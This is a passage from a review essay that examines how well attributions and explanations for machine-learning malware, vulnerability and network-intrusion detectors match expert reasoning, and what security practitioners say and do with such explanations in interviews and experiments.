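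That advice may be premature, because the benign training files all came from a clean Windows installation and one collection of software packages. Published software usually has proper icons and version information, so the models could have learned to recognise well-packaged software instead of hidden programs. Testing them on benign files from other sources would help show which they learned. Missing data may also have favoured static features, because 83% of the training reports lacked values in at least one dynamic set, while static sets were rarely incomplete.

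The rankings also measure different things. Players choose a feature set before they know what it contains, so a popular set may decide few verdicts. SHAP values measure how the contents affect the model's output. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* adds that groups of features in malware data depend so strongly on one another that most of the combinations SHAP evaluates are unrealistic. The exact SHAP ranks are therefore uncertain, but only a large error would move the resource section from last place to first in both models.

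### Why the models failed when they replayed the experts' games

To test the models on only the experts' evidence, Aonzo and colleagues trained one version of each model on the five feature sets that experts bought most often and another on the top seven, again without the antivirus data. With complete inputs, these versions still had AUCs between 0.94 and 0.97. The researchers then took rounds played by the five best experts and gave the models only the sets that the expert had bought in each round, filling in the other sets with the most common values in the data.

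| Player | Files for the five-set test | Files for the seven-set test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 4 of 8 correct | 5 of 13 correct |
| CNN | 3 of 8 correct | 5 of 13 correct |
| Experts | 8 of 8 correct | 13 of 13 correct |

Aonzo and colleagues describe the models' performance as worse than a random guess. It was below chance in three of the four cases, but the samples were small, and a coin toss would get five or fewer of 13 files right 29% of the time. The experts' perfect record is also partly due to selection, since the replay used only the highest-scoring players. Still, the models did far worse than their results with complete inputs would suggest.

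The researchers see this as a sign that the models do not use the same features as human analysts, but a simpler explanation is that the models received incomplete inputs. In the replay, 80% of the experts had bought no more than three sets, so in most cases the researchers had to fill in at least two of five sets or four of seven. They used the most common value, which the model treats as an observation even if it contradicts the rest of the report, whereas a player who hasn't bought the network traffic knows that it is unknown. Feature-removal tests have the same problem.

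Two details support this explanation. The models classified files well from the experts' favourite sets when those sets were complete, so the sets contain enough information for a model to learn from. The seven-set versions also had higher AUCs with complete inputs but a lower share of correct answers in the replay, which Aonzo and colleagues attribute to the larger number of missing values. A fairer replay would use models trained with random feature sets hidden and marked as missing, so that they could learn to work with partial reports. It would also test these retrained models on the same 8 and 13 files with nothing missing, which Aonzo and colleagues do not report.

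Individual files give better evidence that experts and models reason differently. One malicious program contacted a domain that combined the word "phone" with the name of a dynamic DNS service, which lets a server keep its name while its address changes. An analyst would find this odd in a program that had nothing to do with phone calls. The models received a score for how random the domain name looked, and it didn't look random enough to suggest malware. Both models also misclassified a piece of adware that contacted a known malicious domain. All the experts who classified it correctly had looked at its network traffic, and the rules allowed them to search the internet. Network traffic is among the top four kinds of evidence for both experts and models, but the experts could recognise a domain or look it up, while the models had only numbers computed from it.

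In both cases, an expert would consider it sensible for an attribution to rank network traffic first. Agreement at the level of feature sets is therefore a weak form of coherence, because the detector and the expert may still use different information within a set.

### Attributions and vulnerable lines of code

Vulnerable code allows a more precise comparison, because datasets can mark the individual lines that contain a flaw. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, propose a measure called Detection Alignment, which they compute as follows:

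1. Calculate an attribution for each token, the word or word fragment that the detector reads as one unit.
2. Add up the scores in each line l and rescale them, so that every line has a relevance rₗ between 0 and 1.
3. Set gₗ to 1 if the dataset marks the line as vulnerable and to 0 if it doesn't.
4. Calculate DA = Σ min(rₗ, gₗ) / Σ max(rₗ, gₗ).

This is intersection over union with graded scores, so nobody has to choose a cut-off. Because gₗ is always 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to

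DA = relevance of the vulnerable lines / (number of vulnerable lines + relevance of all other lines)

In one function, the flaw was a call to `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits into the reserved memory. The vulnerable line had a relevance of 0.354 and the other lines totaled 7.392, so DA = 0.354 / (1 + 7.392) = 0.042. The detector correctly flagged the function, but the attribution gave more weight to pointer arithmetic and a call to `memcpy`, another copying function.

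Pintore and colleagues trained three detectors, CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-Small, on each of three datasets. All three are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They tested every version on the same 18,864 C and C++ functions from the BigVul dataset, about 1,000 of them vulnerable. They calculated relevance in four ways: from the attention weights of the first layer (which govern how strongly tokens influence one another), from those of the last layer, with a version of LRP for transformers, and with integrated gradients. The table gives the range across these four methods.

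| Training data | Detector | F1 for detecting vulnerable functions | Detection Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.094–0.124 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.085–0.121 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.078–0.122 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.101–0.118 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.091–0.128 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.092–0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | about 0.0001 or less |
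| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005–0.011 |

LineVul trained on PrimeVul had an F1 below 0.01, so Pintore and colleagues left out its alignment. They conclude that detectors reach most of their correct verdicts because of non-vulnerable lines, and suspect spurious correlations.

The scores are average overlaps, so an alignment of 0.1 doesn't mean that the attribution found the vulnerable line in one function out of ten. The paper doesn't report how often the vulnerable line ranked first. If a function has ten lines, and the one vulnerable line has a relevance of 1 and each of the others 0.5, the alignment is only 1 / (1 + 4.5) = 0.18, even though the vulnerable line ranks first. If all ten lines have a relevance of 1, the alignment is still 0.10, even though the attribution contains no information about the flaw.

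The results for Devign suggest that alignment scores around 0.1 may be close to what an uninformative attribution would get. The Devign versions were barely better than a detector that flags every function in the BigVul test, which would have an F1 of 0.10. Yet their alignment was about as high as that of the BigVul versions with an F1 above 0.9. Without a comparison with random or equal line scores, it's hard to say how far the better detectors' attributions are from chance.

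Two features of the test also lower the scores. Every vulnerable function that a detector misses counts as zero, so the scores partly reflect detection performance, which probably contributes to the tiny values for PrimeVul. The detectors also read at most 510 tokens, and 426 of the vulnerable functions were longer. If the flaw was in the part that a detector did not read, no attribution could find it.

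A detector can also use different evidence from experts without relying on a shortcut. For example, whether a call to `strcpy` is dangerous depends on how much memory an earlier line reserved, so a detector that correctly identified the flaw from its cause would need to use both lines. Pintore and colleagues found `memcpy` in 766 vulnerable functions in Devign, compared with 36 for `strcpy`, and suggest that the detector learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerability. But these counts don't include harmless functions. If `memcpy` is just as common in those, its presence doesn't help predict the label, and training would have been unlikely to produce that association.

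*X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) studies a system in which a separate model writes out the vulnerable line. In 90.83% of cases, the model's text did not exactly match any line in the function, so the system replaced it with the most similar real line. This was the right line 83.79% of the time. The result isn't comparable with Detection Alignment, but it suggests that a model trained to locate flaws can often do so, and that the difficulty of the task doesn't fully explain the weak attributions. Le and Huynh warn that the replacement step guarantees only that the line exists, not that it contains the flaw.

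### Exposing shortcuts with decision trees

In 2022, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced Trustee, a tool that helps maintainers to look for shortcuts across many inputs at once. It approximates a detector with a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features that ends in a verdict. Trustee builds the tree in several steps:

1. Run the detector on the training data and record its verdicts.
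2. Train a tree on a random sample to predict these verdicts instead of the true labels.
3. Find inputs on which the tree and the detector disagree, add them to the data with the detector's verdicts, and train another tree. Repeat this, typically 50 times, and keep the tree that agrees best with the detector.
4. Cut the tree down to the k branches that cover the most inputs, so that a person can read it.
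5. Repeat the whole procedure, typically ten times, and return the tree that agrees most with the others.

Trustee also produces a report on the most important features, including the distribution of their values and the effect of retraining the detector without them. Trustee can't determine whether a feature is a shortcut, so a domain expert has to read the tree and investigate.

Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to a published CNN that distinguished virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic. The CNN read the first 784 bytes of each session and had precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee reduced it to a decision tree with only three tests, each on a single byte, and this tree matched all of the CNN's classifications on the test data.

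None of the three bytes made sense as a sign of a VPN. The researchers found that all the ordinary traffic had an Ethernet header, which contains the machines' hardware addresses, while roughly 90% of the VPN traffic did not. The same byte position therefore meant different things in the two classes. Byte 49, which the tree tests first, gave the transport protocol (6 or 17) in most VPN samples and part of a hardware address in the other samples. The detector had learned a difference in how the traffic was recorded.

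An expert would give this explanation a low score for coherence, but it was more useful than a sensible-looking one would have been, because it helped the researchers find a fault in the data that didn't show in the accuracy figures. Jacobs and colleagues want a tree's rules to agree largely with experts' knowledge, but their best finding came from a tree whose rules did not agree with it.

They also tested the tree by altering the VPN samples. If the detector really worked like the tree, changing the three bytes to resemble ordinary traffic should have reversed its verdicts. Instead, its F1 stayed at 0.955. Only when the researchers altered whole ranges of bytes did performance collapse:

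| Altered bytes | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The decision tree matched all of the detector's verdicts on the original data but left out most of what the detector used. The detector used many overlapping shortcuts in the headers, and the tree needed only three of them. The tree's top features were therefore useful for identifying the kind of fault, but they described the detector's computations poorly. Removing only those three bytes would not have fixed the detector, because it could still have used the other shortcuts.

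An explanation can also seem sensible when the detector relies on a quirk of its training data. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on a public intrusion dataset that included Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back the contents of its memory. In the tree used to explain the forest, the size of the largest packet sent by the server was enough to identify every Heartbleed sample. This seems reasonable, since large replies are part of the attack. But the attacker in the dataset had also kept each connection open between messages, which gave the attack traffic unusually long total gaps between packets. Jacobs and colleagues then generated 1,000 new attacks with similar packet sizes but closed the connection after each successful reply, and the detector missed them all. An analyst who saw only the packet-size rule would have had little reason to expect this failure.

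Detectors with thousands of features can have many such shortcuts. A third detector used 4,480 features, each based on one bit of a packet header, and had an F1 of 0.999 on the same dataset. The tree relied on a field that limits how many network hops a packet can make, which separated the classes because the attackers' machines were outside the network and the ordinary users' were inside. The researchers removed that field and other important ones until only the options in one header were left, and the retrained detector still had an F1 of 0.990. On real traffic from a university campus, it recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows.

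### Compiler traces and certificates in malware detectors

Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, used Trustee to examine detectors of Windows malware, focusing on packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's code until it runs. Malware authors and software companies both pack their programs, but if most malware in the training data is packed and most benign software isn't, a detector can learn to recognise packing instead of malicious code.

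Researchers trained the neural network TabNet on six versions of a dataset with more than 56,000 features. Each version had 4,396 packed malicious files and 4,396 benign files, but the share of benign files that were packed rose from 0% to 100% across the versions. The researchers trained the detector five times on each version, extracted the most important features with Trustee, and looked up those features in the files with the help of security experts.

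When all the malware was packed and none of the benign software was, the string "QQSV" ranked first in four of the five runs. In one of those runs, it occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign files and only 339 of the malicious ones. The letters are the text form of four machine instructions that save values at the start of a function, and Mohammed and Zhang traced them to a Microsoft compiler. Packing hides these instructions, so the string showed that a file was unpacked and came from a common compiler. Other important features included the randomness of the file's sections, which packing increases.

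Once a fifth of the benign files were packed, byte strings from digital certificates, which identify a program's publisher, became the dominant features. In one run with 40% of the benign files packed, the top string occurred in 67% of the packed benign files, 61% of the unpacked benign files and 4% of the malware. Certificate strings remained dominant even when every file was packed and packing could no longer distinguish malware from benign files. Mohammed and Zhang found similar patterns with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and therefore attribute them to the data rather than the type of detector.

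Balancing the data thus removed one shortcut and exposed another possible one, the certificate strings. Mohammed and Zhang classify these strings as artefacts because they don't describe malicious behaviour, but the experts in the malware game ranked the signature fourth among their 13 sources of evidence. A missing signature is a reasonable ground for suspicion, even though it doesn't show what the program does.

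The detector and the experts may still use signatures differently. Players in the game could see whether a signature was valid, and one malicious file had an invalid one. A byte string shows only that certificate data are present. If the detector relies on the string, an attacker could make malware look more benign by copying a certificate from another program, even without being able to produce a valid signature. Adding such data to malicious files and rerunning the detector would test this directly. Mohammed and Zhang counted how often each string occurred but didn't alter any files.

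Mohammed and Zhang's method also has the weakness that the VPN case revealed. They report the importance of features in Trustee's trees, but not how well those trees matched the detectors. On a second dataset, EMBER, the tree in each of two runs used only one feature, with an importance of 1.0, and the feature was different each time. They conclude that the detector depends almost entirely on one feature. It seems more likely that many useful features were available to the detector and that each small tree needed only one.

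### Checking explanations against catalogued behaviours

Manual inspection of this kind takes too long to do for every alert. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) proposes automating part of the comparison with a "semantic consistency" score. For each file, the score compares the behaviours that the detector's top features suggest with those assigned by capa, a rule-based tool for identifying what a program can do. For example, an imported function for reading the keyboard suggests that the file records keystrokes. Both sets of behaviours use the vocabulary of MITRE ATT&CK and the Malware Behavior Catalog, a similar catalogue for malware.

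If M is the set from the attribution and R is the reference set, the score is

C = 2|M ∩ R| / (|M| + |R|)

C is the F1 of the two sets. If the top features correspond to keylogging and network contact, and capa lists keylogging, encryption and automatic restart, the sets share one behaviour and C = 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. Two people would independently decide which features correspond to which behaviours. A baseline with shuffled correspondences would show how much agreement to expect by chance, since a behaviour that most malware shares would match often even if the attribution were uninformative.

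Alharbi and Syed describe the design and a plan to test it on EMBER2024, a newer version of the EMBER dataset with millions of Windows files, but they report no results. One planned test is whether the score is higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones among the files at the top of the queue. Until someone runs that test, it is unknown whether the score would help an analyst decide which alerts to trust.

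Alharbi and Syed caution that agreement would show plausibility, not correctness. A low score could also result from gaps in the list of correspondences or in capa's rules. A high score can be misleading because the score ignores features that don't correspond to any behaviour. Suppose nine of a file's top ten features are certificate strings and the tenth is a keyboard function. If capa lists only keylogging, the file gets the maximum score of 1, although the attribution consists mostly of features that Mohammed and Zhang would call artefacts. If all ten are certificate strings, the file gets no score and is labelled "not interpretable from available features". Alharbi and Syed plan to report how many features the correspondences cover, and analysts would need to see that number next to each score.

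The unscored and low-scoring files may be the most useful to a maintainer, because a detector that has learned the wrong thing should produce many of them. A tool that hid incoherent explanations from analysts would therefore still have to keep them for the maintainer.

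## What practitioners say in interviews and surveys

Bhusal and colleagues interviewed one expert per detector, so they couldn't tell how common a complaint was. Larger studies have asked dozens of practitioners what they want from explanations. Most like the idea of having explanations, but much of what they ask for is information about the attack, which an attribution usually doesn't contain.

### Who took part and what they saw

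*Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 18 practitioners about security tools based on machine learning (ML). The participants were seven managers, three security engineers, three researchers, two developers, two security analysts and one penetration tester. Sixteen used security tools and 12 built them. The interviews therefore reflect the views of people who buy, build and manage detectors more than those of the analysts who work through the alerts, although eight participants also responded to incidents.

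Participants in these interviews responded to descriptions of explanations and did not try out an explanation tool. In the interview guide that Mink and colleagues published, the interviewer asks participants to imagine that a tool has unexpectedly labelled something as malicious, then describes several kinds of explanation, asks whether each would help, and posts one-line definitions in the chat. The table gives an example of each kind and the number of participants who had come across it before, who expected it to help, and who would use it to check the model or to understand the security event.

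| Explanation | Example | Had met it before | Expected it to help | To check the model | To understand the event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highlighted features | The file contacts a server known to control malware | 3 | 15 | 7 | 5 (including history) |
| Prediction confidence | The file is malicious with 90% confidence | 7 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Similar examples | The file resembles three known malware files | 3 | 16 | 3 | 5 |
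| Object history | Earlier attacks in which tools flagged this file | 4 | 16 | 2 | 5 (including features) |

These favourable numbers are weak evidence, because it is easy to say yes to "would you find that helpful?" Fifteen participants liked highlighted features, but only three had ever encountered them, so at least 12 were judging something they had never used. The example was also easy. Any analyst understands why contact with a malware server is suspicious, whereas the PDF detector's `pos_image_avg` would have been a harder test. Even so, two participants thought none of the four explanations would be enough for their needs.

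Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, reached more people who handle alerts. They surveyed 248 practitioners online and interviewed 24, of whom nine did triage, 11 responded to incidents and four were threat hunters or other senior analysts. (Threat hunters look for intruders who haven't triggered an alert.) The interviewees had one to seven years of experience. Survey respondents saw screenshots of two dashboards with attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines, and chose the formats they found most actionable or trustworthy. Some interviewees assessed explanations written by a language model for realistic alerts, such as one about a phishing link.

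The survey adds less than its size suggests, because the paper reports no percentages from it and draws its six main findings from the interviews. The number of respondents is also uncertain. An earlier version of the paper reports 236 responses, including some AI-generated ones that the researchers screened out. The later version gives 248 and doesn't mention AI-generated responses, so it's unclear how the two figures relate.

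In a smaller study, *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov (2022) interviewed several analysts about alerts explained with the attribution methods SHAP and LIME. They found that the highlighted features could give analysts valuable insights.

### Explaining the detector and explaining the event

Ten of the 18 participants wanted to use explanations to check whether the model was correct, and nine wanted to use them to understand the security event. The two numbers are swapped in the appendix's codebook, so the difference between them means little. Mink and colleagues argue that research has concentrated on checking the model and neglected understanding the event.

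An explanation of the detector describes why it gave a verdict, and can be faithful even when the verdict is wrong. An explanation of the event describes what happened, who did it and what else they may have reached. It is correct if it matches the facts, even if the detector used none of them.

Rastogi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a log entry about a failed login by a non-existent user, `admin`. LIME would highlight words such as "failed password" and "invalid user". The researchers would rather tell the analyst that the same address has tried to log in to several machines, that `admin` is not a valid user on this one, and that the activity matches a known campaign. A tool could find all of this by searching logs, user records and threat reports, without analyzing the detector.

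Highlighted features can serve both goals, but only if the analyst recognises them as part of the event. Confidence scores helped only with checking the model and deciding which alerts to investigate. One manager would have staff manually investigate anything below 70% certainty, and liked that a percentage is easy to explain to business colleagues. A researcher thought such percentages would make security people nervous, because "you don't want to be 72% confident" when the stakes are high.

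Similar examples were more useful for understanding events. A manager said that an attacker who got in once may try the same approach again, so analysts can use a past case to anticipate the attacker's next step and see what stopped them before. This manager wanted examples from the last 90 to 120 days, because attacks within that period probably belong to the same campaign. A developer wanted examples from the analyst's own environment, since examples from everywhere had confused people. A security engineer would look for similar network packets with different verdicts, because if an earlier packet had passed as benign, either the model had changed or the team had missed an attack.

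Participants also wanted information that none of the four kinds of explanation provided, such as which addresses and ports to block, what the malware could do, and whether someone was targeting them specifically. One researcher wanted to compare a model before and after retraining to learn how attackers had changed. That could work, but the model would also change if the new training data came from a different source or recording method, which is the kind of difference the VPN detector had learned.

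The analysts whom Rastogi and colleagues interviewed also have to work out whether several serious alerts that arrive together belong to a single incident. An attribution for one verdict can't show this, so the researchers recommend explanations that combine related alerts into a narrative.

Their own example contains two mistakes. It starts with three log entries, for a failed login, a switch to the administrator account and an outgoing connection. The narrative describes these as brute-force access, followed by a gain in privileges and possible data theft. But a single failed login is poor evidence of brute force, which means trying many passwords. The narrative also classifies the activity as use of the Windows command shell, although the log comes from a Unix-like system. A removal test would not catch either mistake, because the narrative contains no claim about the detector. Someone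 would have to check the narrative against the logs.

### Comparing the detector's reasons with one's own

Participants told Mink and colleagues that they would compare highlighted features with their own understanding of an attack. Some expected to correct the model, and one developer imagined a security expert telling an ML expert, "Okay, your network is learning this, but it should not." Jacobs and colleagues made a similar check when they traced the VPN detector's odd features to a fault in its data.

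Others expected the model to correct them. One manager said that a model pointing out a characteristic to look for would shape the manager's rules of thumb and later actions. A researcher expected highlighted information to show more about what was happening on the network or in an Android app.

Both reactions are sensible, but they lead to opposite responses to the same surprising feature. If a detector highlighted the signing artefact from the earlier worked example, the developer would want to remove it from the model, while the manager might start looking for it in other files. If the artefact is a shortcut, the explanation would then have led the manager to repeat the detector's mistake. The paper describes no method for deciding which side is wrong, and participants would need something like the tests on new files described earlier.

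An explanation that matches expert knowledge can also mislead people, as happened in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment. The penetration tester, who was sceptical of ML, would have been more comfortable with a model that supported its verdicts with similar, correct examples, but such a model may reach its verdicts for other reasons.

### False positives and unreadable rules

Practitioners had more basic complaints about detectors than a lack of explanations. Mink and colleagues conclude that poor effectiveness, meaning incorrect classification under normal conditions, is still a key obstacle to adopting ML tools, although researchers tend to blame poor usability.

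Ten participants named effectiveness as a factor in choosing tools, and ten named usability, which includes understanding a tool's output, so these counts alone don't show that effectiveness matters more. The evidence that it does comes from how participants talked about errors. Seventeen described weaknesses in the effectiveness of ML, compared with 13 who thought its usability was poor. Several said that false positives would make them or their customers stop using a tool, and one manager said that customers would "immediately throw it out". Participants were more forgiving of missed attacks, partly because another tool might catch them.

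Explanations can help analysts handle false positives faster, but someone still has to review each one. If a detector raises 500 false alarms a day and a good explanation lets an analyst dismiss each one in a minute, the team still spends more than eight hours a day on them. A manager with that problem would sensibly ask for fewer false alarms first.

Many participants used ML alongside hand-written rules, and the rules got better reviews. Seven participants called rules usable and two mentioned problems with them, while four called ML usable and 13 mentioned problems with it. A security engineer said it was easier to trace an alert back to the rule that raised it than to see why an ML tool had flagged something.

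This advantage shrinks when rules are complicated or when someone else wrote them. A manager described colleagues who couldn't interpret an alert and looked for the rule's author to ask what it meant. A researcher who checked YARA rules, which describe malware patterns, by running them on historical data called this "basically the same process" as checking an ML model.

The matching rule is a completely faithful explanation of a rule-based alert, because it is the computation that raised the alert. The manager's colleagues had the rule but still didn't understand the alert, because they didn't know why somebody had thought the pattern suspicious. Even a perfect attribution for a trained detector would leave out that reason, and there is no rule author whom analysts could ask for it.

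### How much detail analysts want

Analysts in the interviews by Rastogi and colleagues wanted a short summary, indicators such as known malicious domains, and clear next steps. One said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." Participants rarely mentioned using detailed graphs of feature scores or measures of uncertainty in real time. An incident responder would look at the main analysis and the immediate actions first, and leave feature scores and information about regulations for later.

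Some participants did see a use for attributions. One thought they could help in deeper investigations, and another said they showed clearly why the tool had flagged an alert, which made the risk easier to communicate. Several people with three or more years in the job had little need for basic descriptions of attacks or step-by-step instructions, but thought these would help newcomers. One manager found a confidence score of limited use without context about how the tool had calculated it.

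The researchers summarise their view in a "Trust–Explainability curve", on which trust first rises as explanations become more detailed and then falls once there is too much detail. To draw it, they coded statements from the interviews for complexity and trust, and averaged the trust scores at each level. But the data in their appendix don't show a fall. The table there has 20 entries from ten analysts, with average trust scores of:

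- 4.8 out of 10 for low complexity (four entries),
- 6.5 for medium complexity (ten entries),
- 8.3 for high complexity (six entries).

The table leaves out some of the data, and the missing entries may differ from those shown. The coding is a bigger problem, because an entry praising clear immediate actions is coded as high complexity while another praising the "immediate action box" is coded as medium. The scores may partly reflect how much people liked practical advice. Analysts complained about too much detail, but the data are not enough to determine the point at which more detail starts to reduce trust.

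*How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* (Singh and Mulgund, 2025) reports on 12 interviews with threat analysts, security chiefs and engineers who build detection systems. ("Infobesity" means information overload.) Singh and Mulgund found that explanations moved people's attention from the events to the machine's reasons. Staff had to read and check confidence scores, attributions and records of where the information came from, which the researchers call "explanation load". An analyst's job takes longer if a tool saves three minutes of searching through logs but adds four minutes of checking its reasons.

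Similar complaints persist in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a literature survey that lists three main barriers: poor integration with other tools, formats that don't match the concepts security staff use, and delays during live investigations. Better attribution scores would not remove the first two barriers.

### Wrong explanations and bad advice

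A security engineer suggested to Mink and colleagues that a wrong explanation could be worse than none if it persuades an analyst to close a real alert. An analyst proposed warning users that the machine can be wrong and showing them any inconsistent signals. The worry wasn't entirely spontaneous, since interviewers had instructions to ask any participant who hadn't mentioned it whether a false explanation could mislead them.

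Recommended actions carry a greater risk because a wrong one can do damage directly. The manager who most wanted to know which addresses and ports to block also called such advice risky. Another manager saw little need for it because their team already had playbooks (approved instructions for each type of incident), and a tool's advice could contradict them. A third manager worried that explanations might reveal a vendor's intellectual property to its customers.

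Participants in the study by Rastogi and colleagues were more relaxed about errors and willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanations seemed relevant and supported by evidence. One analyst reasoned that extra information with 60% accuracy could still save time in almost 60% of cases, and that users would learn from experience when it was wrong.

This argument leaves out the harm done by the 40% of explanations that are wrong. If a correct explanation saves two minutes and a wrong one wastes five, analysts lose an average of 0.8 minutes per alert. The tool saves time only if a wrong explanation wastes less than one and a half times what a correct one saves, and a missed intrusion does far more harm than that. Learning when to distrust the tool would help, but only if analysts find out which explanations were wrong, and they often won't if they closed the alert.

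### Transparency and autonomy

Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Autonomy*, asked a more senior group how independently AI should be allowed to act. They interviewed 27 security experts with an average of 15 years of experience, mostly heads of information security and mostly in Switzerland. For each of their tasks, the experts considered five levels of autonomy:

1. The AI makes recommendations and a person decides.
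2. The AI proposes an action and carries it out if a person approves.
3. The AI acts unless a person vetoes the action.
4. The AI acts and then informs a person.
5. The AI acts without informing anyone.

The experts' choices depended on the task, the risks and benefits, and their trust in the AI. Trust in turn depended on human oversight, experience with the tool, and transparency. The interviewers asked what the experts would need to trust AI but didn't suggest explanations, so the experts' frequent mentions of transparency are better evidence that it concerns them than if they had only agreed that they wanted a feature the interviewers described.

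The experts meant several things by transparency. They wanted to know which parameters had led to a result, so that they could judge whether it was correct and justify it to management and legal authorities. An attribution could help with this. They also wanted to know how the model worked, what data its developers had trained it on, and where it stored the organisation's own data, none of which an attribution shows. One expert wanted a tool to make the same decision every time under the same conditions. LIME's unstable feature lists could disappoint this expert even if the detector were consistent.

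Roch and colleagues argue that when an expert and an AI disagree, the expert has to understand what led to the disagreement to correct the result. They recommend explanation methods as a promising way to provide this understanding. The interviews support the need for it but don't test whether explanation methods meet that need, because the experts didn't use explanations to resolve any disagreements.

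The five levels also suggest when an explanation would be useful. Experts wanted to approve major responses, such as isolating infected machines, so they would need an explanation before deciding. For log analysis and phishing detection, they were willing to let the AI act and inform them afterwards. They considered malware detection a routine task that the AI could perform without reporting each action, since constant messages would overload them. At that level, few people would read an explanation of a single verdict. Explanations would matter more when the organisation decides whether to give the detector this much freedom, and when a maintainer reviews its mistakes.

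One expert's motto was "never trust, and verify". The researchers point out that checking everything would cancel much of the benefit of automation and make the AI too slow for attacks that take place in under an hour.

### Wanting explanations and using them

When Mink and colleagues asked whether explanations would change participants' opinion of ML tools, seven said they would be more likely to adopt one and three said it would make no difference. The seven were predicting how they would act with a tool they hadn't tried and whose price they hadn't been told. One manager didn't know anyone who acted on an alert without investigating it first. For people who always investigate, an explanation is valuable only if it shortens the investigation, and none of the interviews measured whether it does.

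The only performance figures in these studies come from Rastogi and colleagues, whose proposed system, CORTEX, adapts explanations to the analyst's role and the alert's urgency. They report that analysts in a simulated operations centre took an average of 3.3 minutes per alert with CORTEX and 4.1 minutes with basic explanations, over ten alerts. They do not report how many analysts took part or how they were assigned to the two systems, so the difference could be due to chance or to more experienced analysts in one group.

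The paper also reports that users' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with CORTEX, compared with 64% without it. This is an improvement only if the model's confidence is justified. If the model is 95% confident in a wrong verdict, an analyst whose trust matches that confidence will make a mistake that a less trusting analyst would avoid.

People can also ask for explanations and then ignore them when they are busy. In a pilot study of a deployment at Sandia National Laboratories, analysts made little use of the explanation tools, and the tools didn't make their decisions more accurate. Interviews are still useful for learning what information people lack and which formats they can't read. But to test whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to let people judge real alerts with and without it, as Roch and colleagues did in a 2026 experiment.

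## Experiments on decisions made with explanations

Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026), in *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, asked 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge to decide, with an AI's help, whether to block internet domains. Blocking a domain stops an organisation's machines from contacting it. A wrong block can cut staff off from a service they need, and failing to block a malicious domain leaves them exposed to malware or phishing. Different people worked under different conditions (a between-subjects design). The researchers measured trust in the AI, usability, perceived task load (how demanding the work felt) and how well person and AI performed together.

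Participants reported lower trust after working with the AI with explanations, and they performed no better. Their perceived task load didn't rise, although practitioners often worry that explanations add work. The fall in trust is surprising because security experts had told Roch and colleagues in the 2024 interviews that their trust in AI depended partly on transparency.

The lack of improvement in performance doesn't rule out a modest benefit. If the 139 people had been split into two equal groups, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation between the groups' averages, and a smaller chance of detecting a smaller difference. With more than two groups, small effects would have been even harder to detect.

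### Why trust might have fallen

Roch and colleagues suggest two reasons, based on qualitative results. Participants applied their own criteria for judging a domain, and seeing the AI's decision boundaries may have introduced ambiguity. A decision boundary is the point at which the verdict changes. For example, if an AI blocks domains registered less than 30 days ago, an explanation might show that it blocked one because the domain was 29 days old. The verdict alone looks firm, but the explanation shows that it would have been reversed a day later.

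These accounts make different predictions. If people distrust an AI because its criteria differ from theirs, trust should fall most when the explanation leaves out features they consider important, even for an obviously malicious domain. A researcher could test this by asking participants for their criteria before showing them any explanations. If the boundary between malicious and benign domains is the problem, trust should fall most for borderline domains, even when the participant and the AI use the same criteria. Retraining the AI on features that experts use could help with differing criteria, but it would not remove the borderline cases.

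Trust may also have fallen for a good reason, if explanations helped participants notice mistakes. A bad first impression could have lowered it too. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* describes "persistent resistance", in which early failures leave analysts sceptical of a tool even after it improves. Varying when the AI makes its first mistake would test this. The qualitative results can't be used to tell which cause is right, because people who distrust an AI for one reason may give another when asked.

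A similar pattern appears outside security. In a study of 344 people, Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues (2025, *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection*) found that explanations alone did not raise trust or usability and sometimes introduced uncertainty. The result of Roch and colleagues is therefore less likely to be peculiar to domain blocking, though the causes may differ.

The account that participants judged domains by their own criteria also fits poorly with the claim in the paper's title that people "still rely" on the AI, since someone who did this for every domain would have little need of it. Both could be true if participants used their own criteria for domains they understood and followed the AI on the others. Checking this would require comparing their decisions with the AI's verdicts for each domain.

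### When lower trust is a fitting response

Lower trust is a fault if the AI is usually right and people start to reject its good advice. It is a fitting response if they start to reject its bad advice. For a decision with two options, such as block or allow, the accuracy of a person working with an AI is

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here *p* is the share of the AI's verdicts that are correct, *a* is how often the person follows a correct verdict, and *b* is how often the person follows a wrong one. A useful explanation lowers *b* without lowering *a* much.

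Suppose people without explanations follow 95% of right verdicts and 60% of wrong ones. Explanations make them more sceptical, so that they follow 90% of right verdicts and 40% of wrong ones. The effect on their accuracy depends on the AI:

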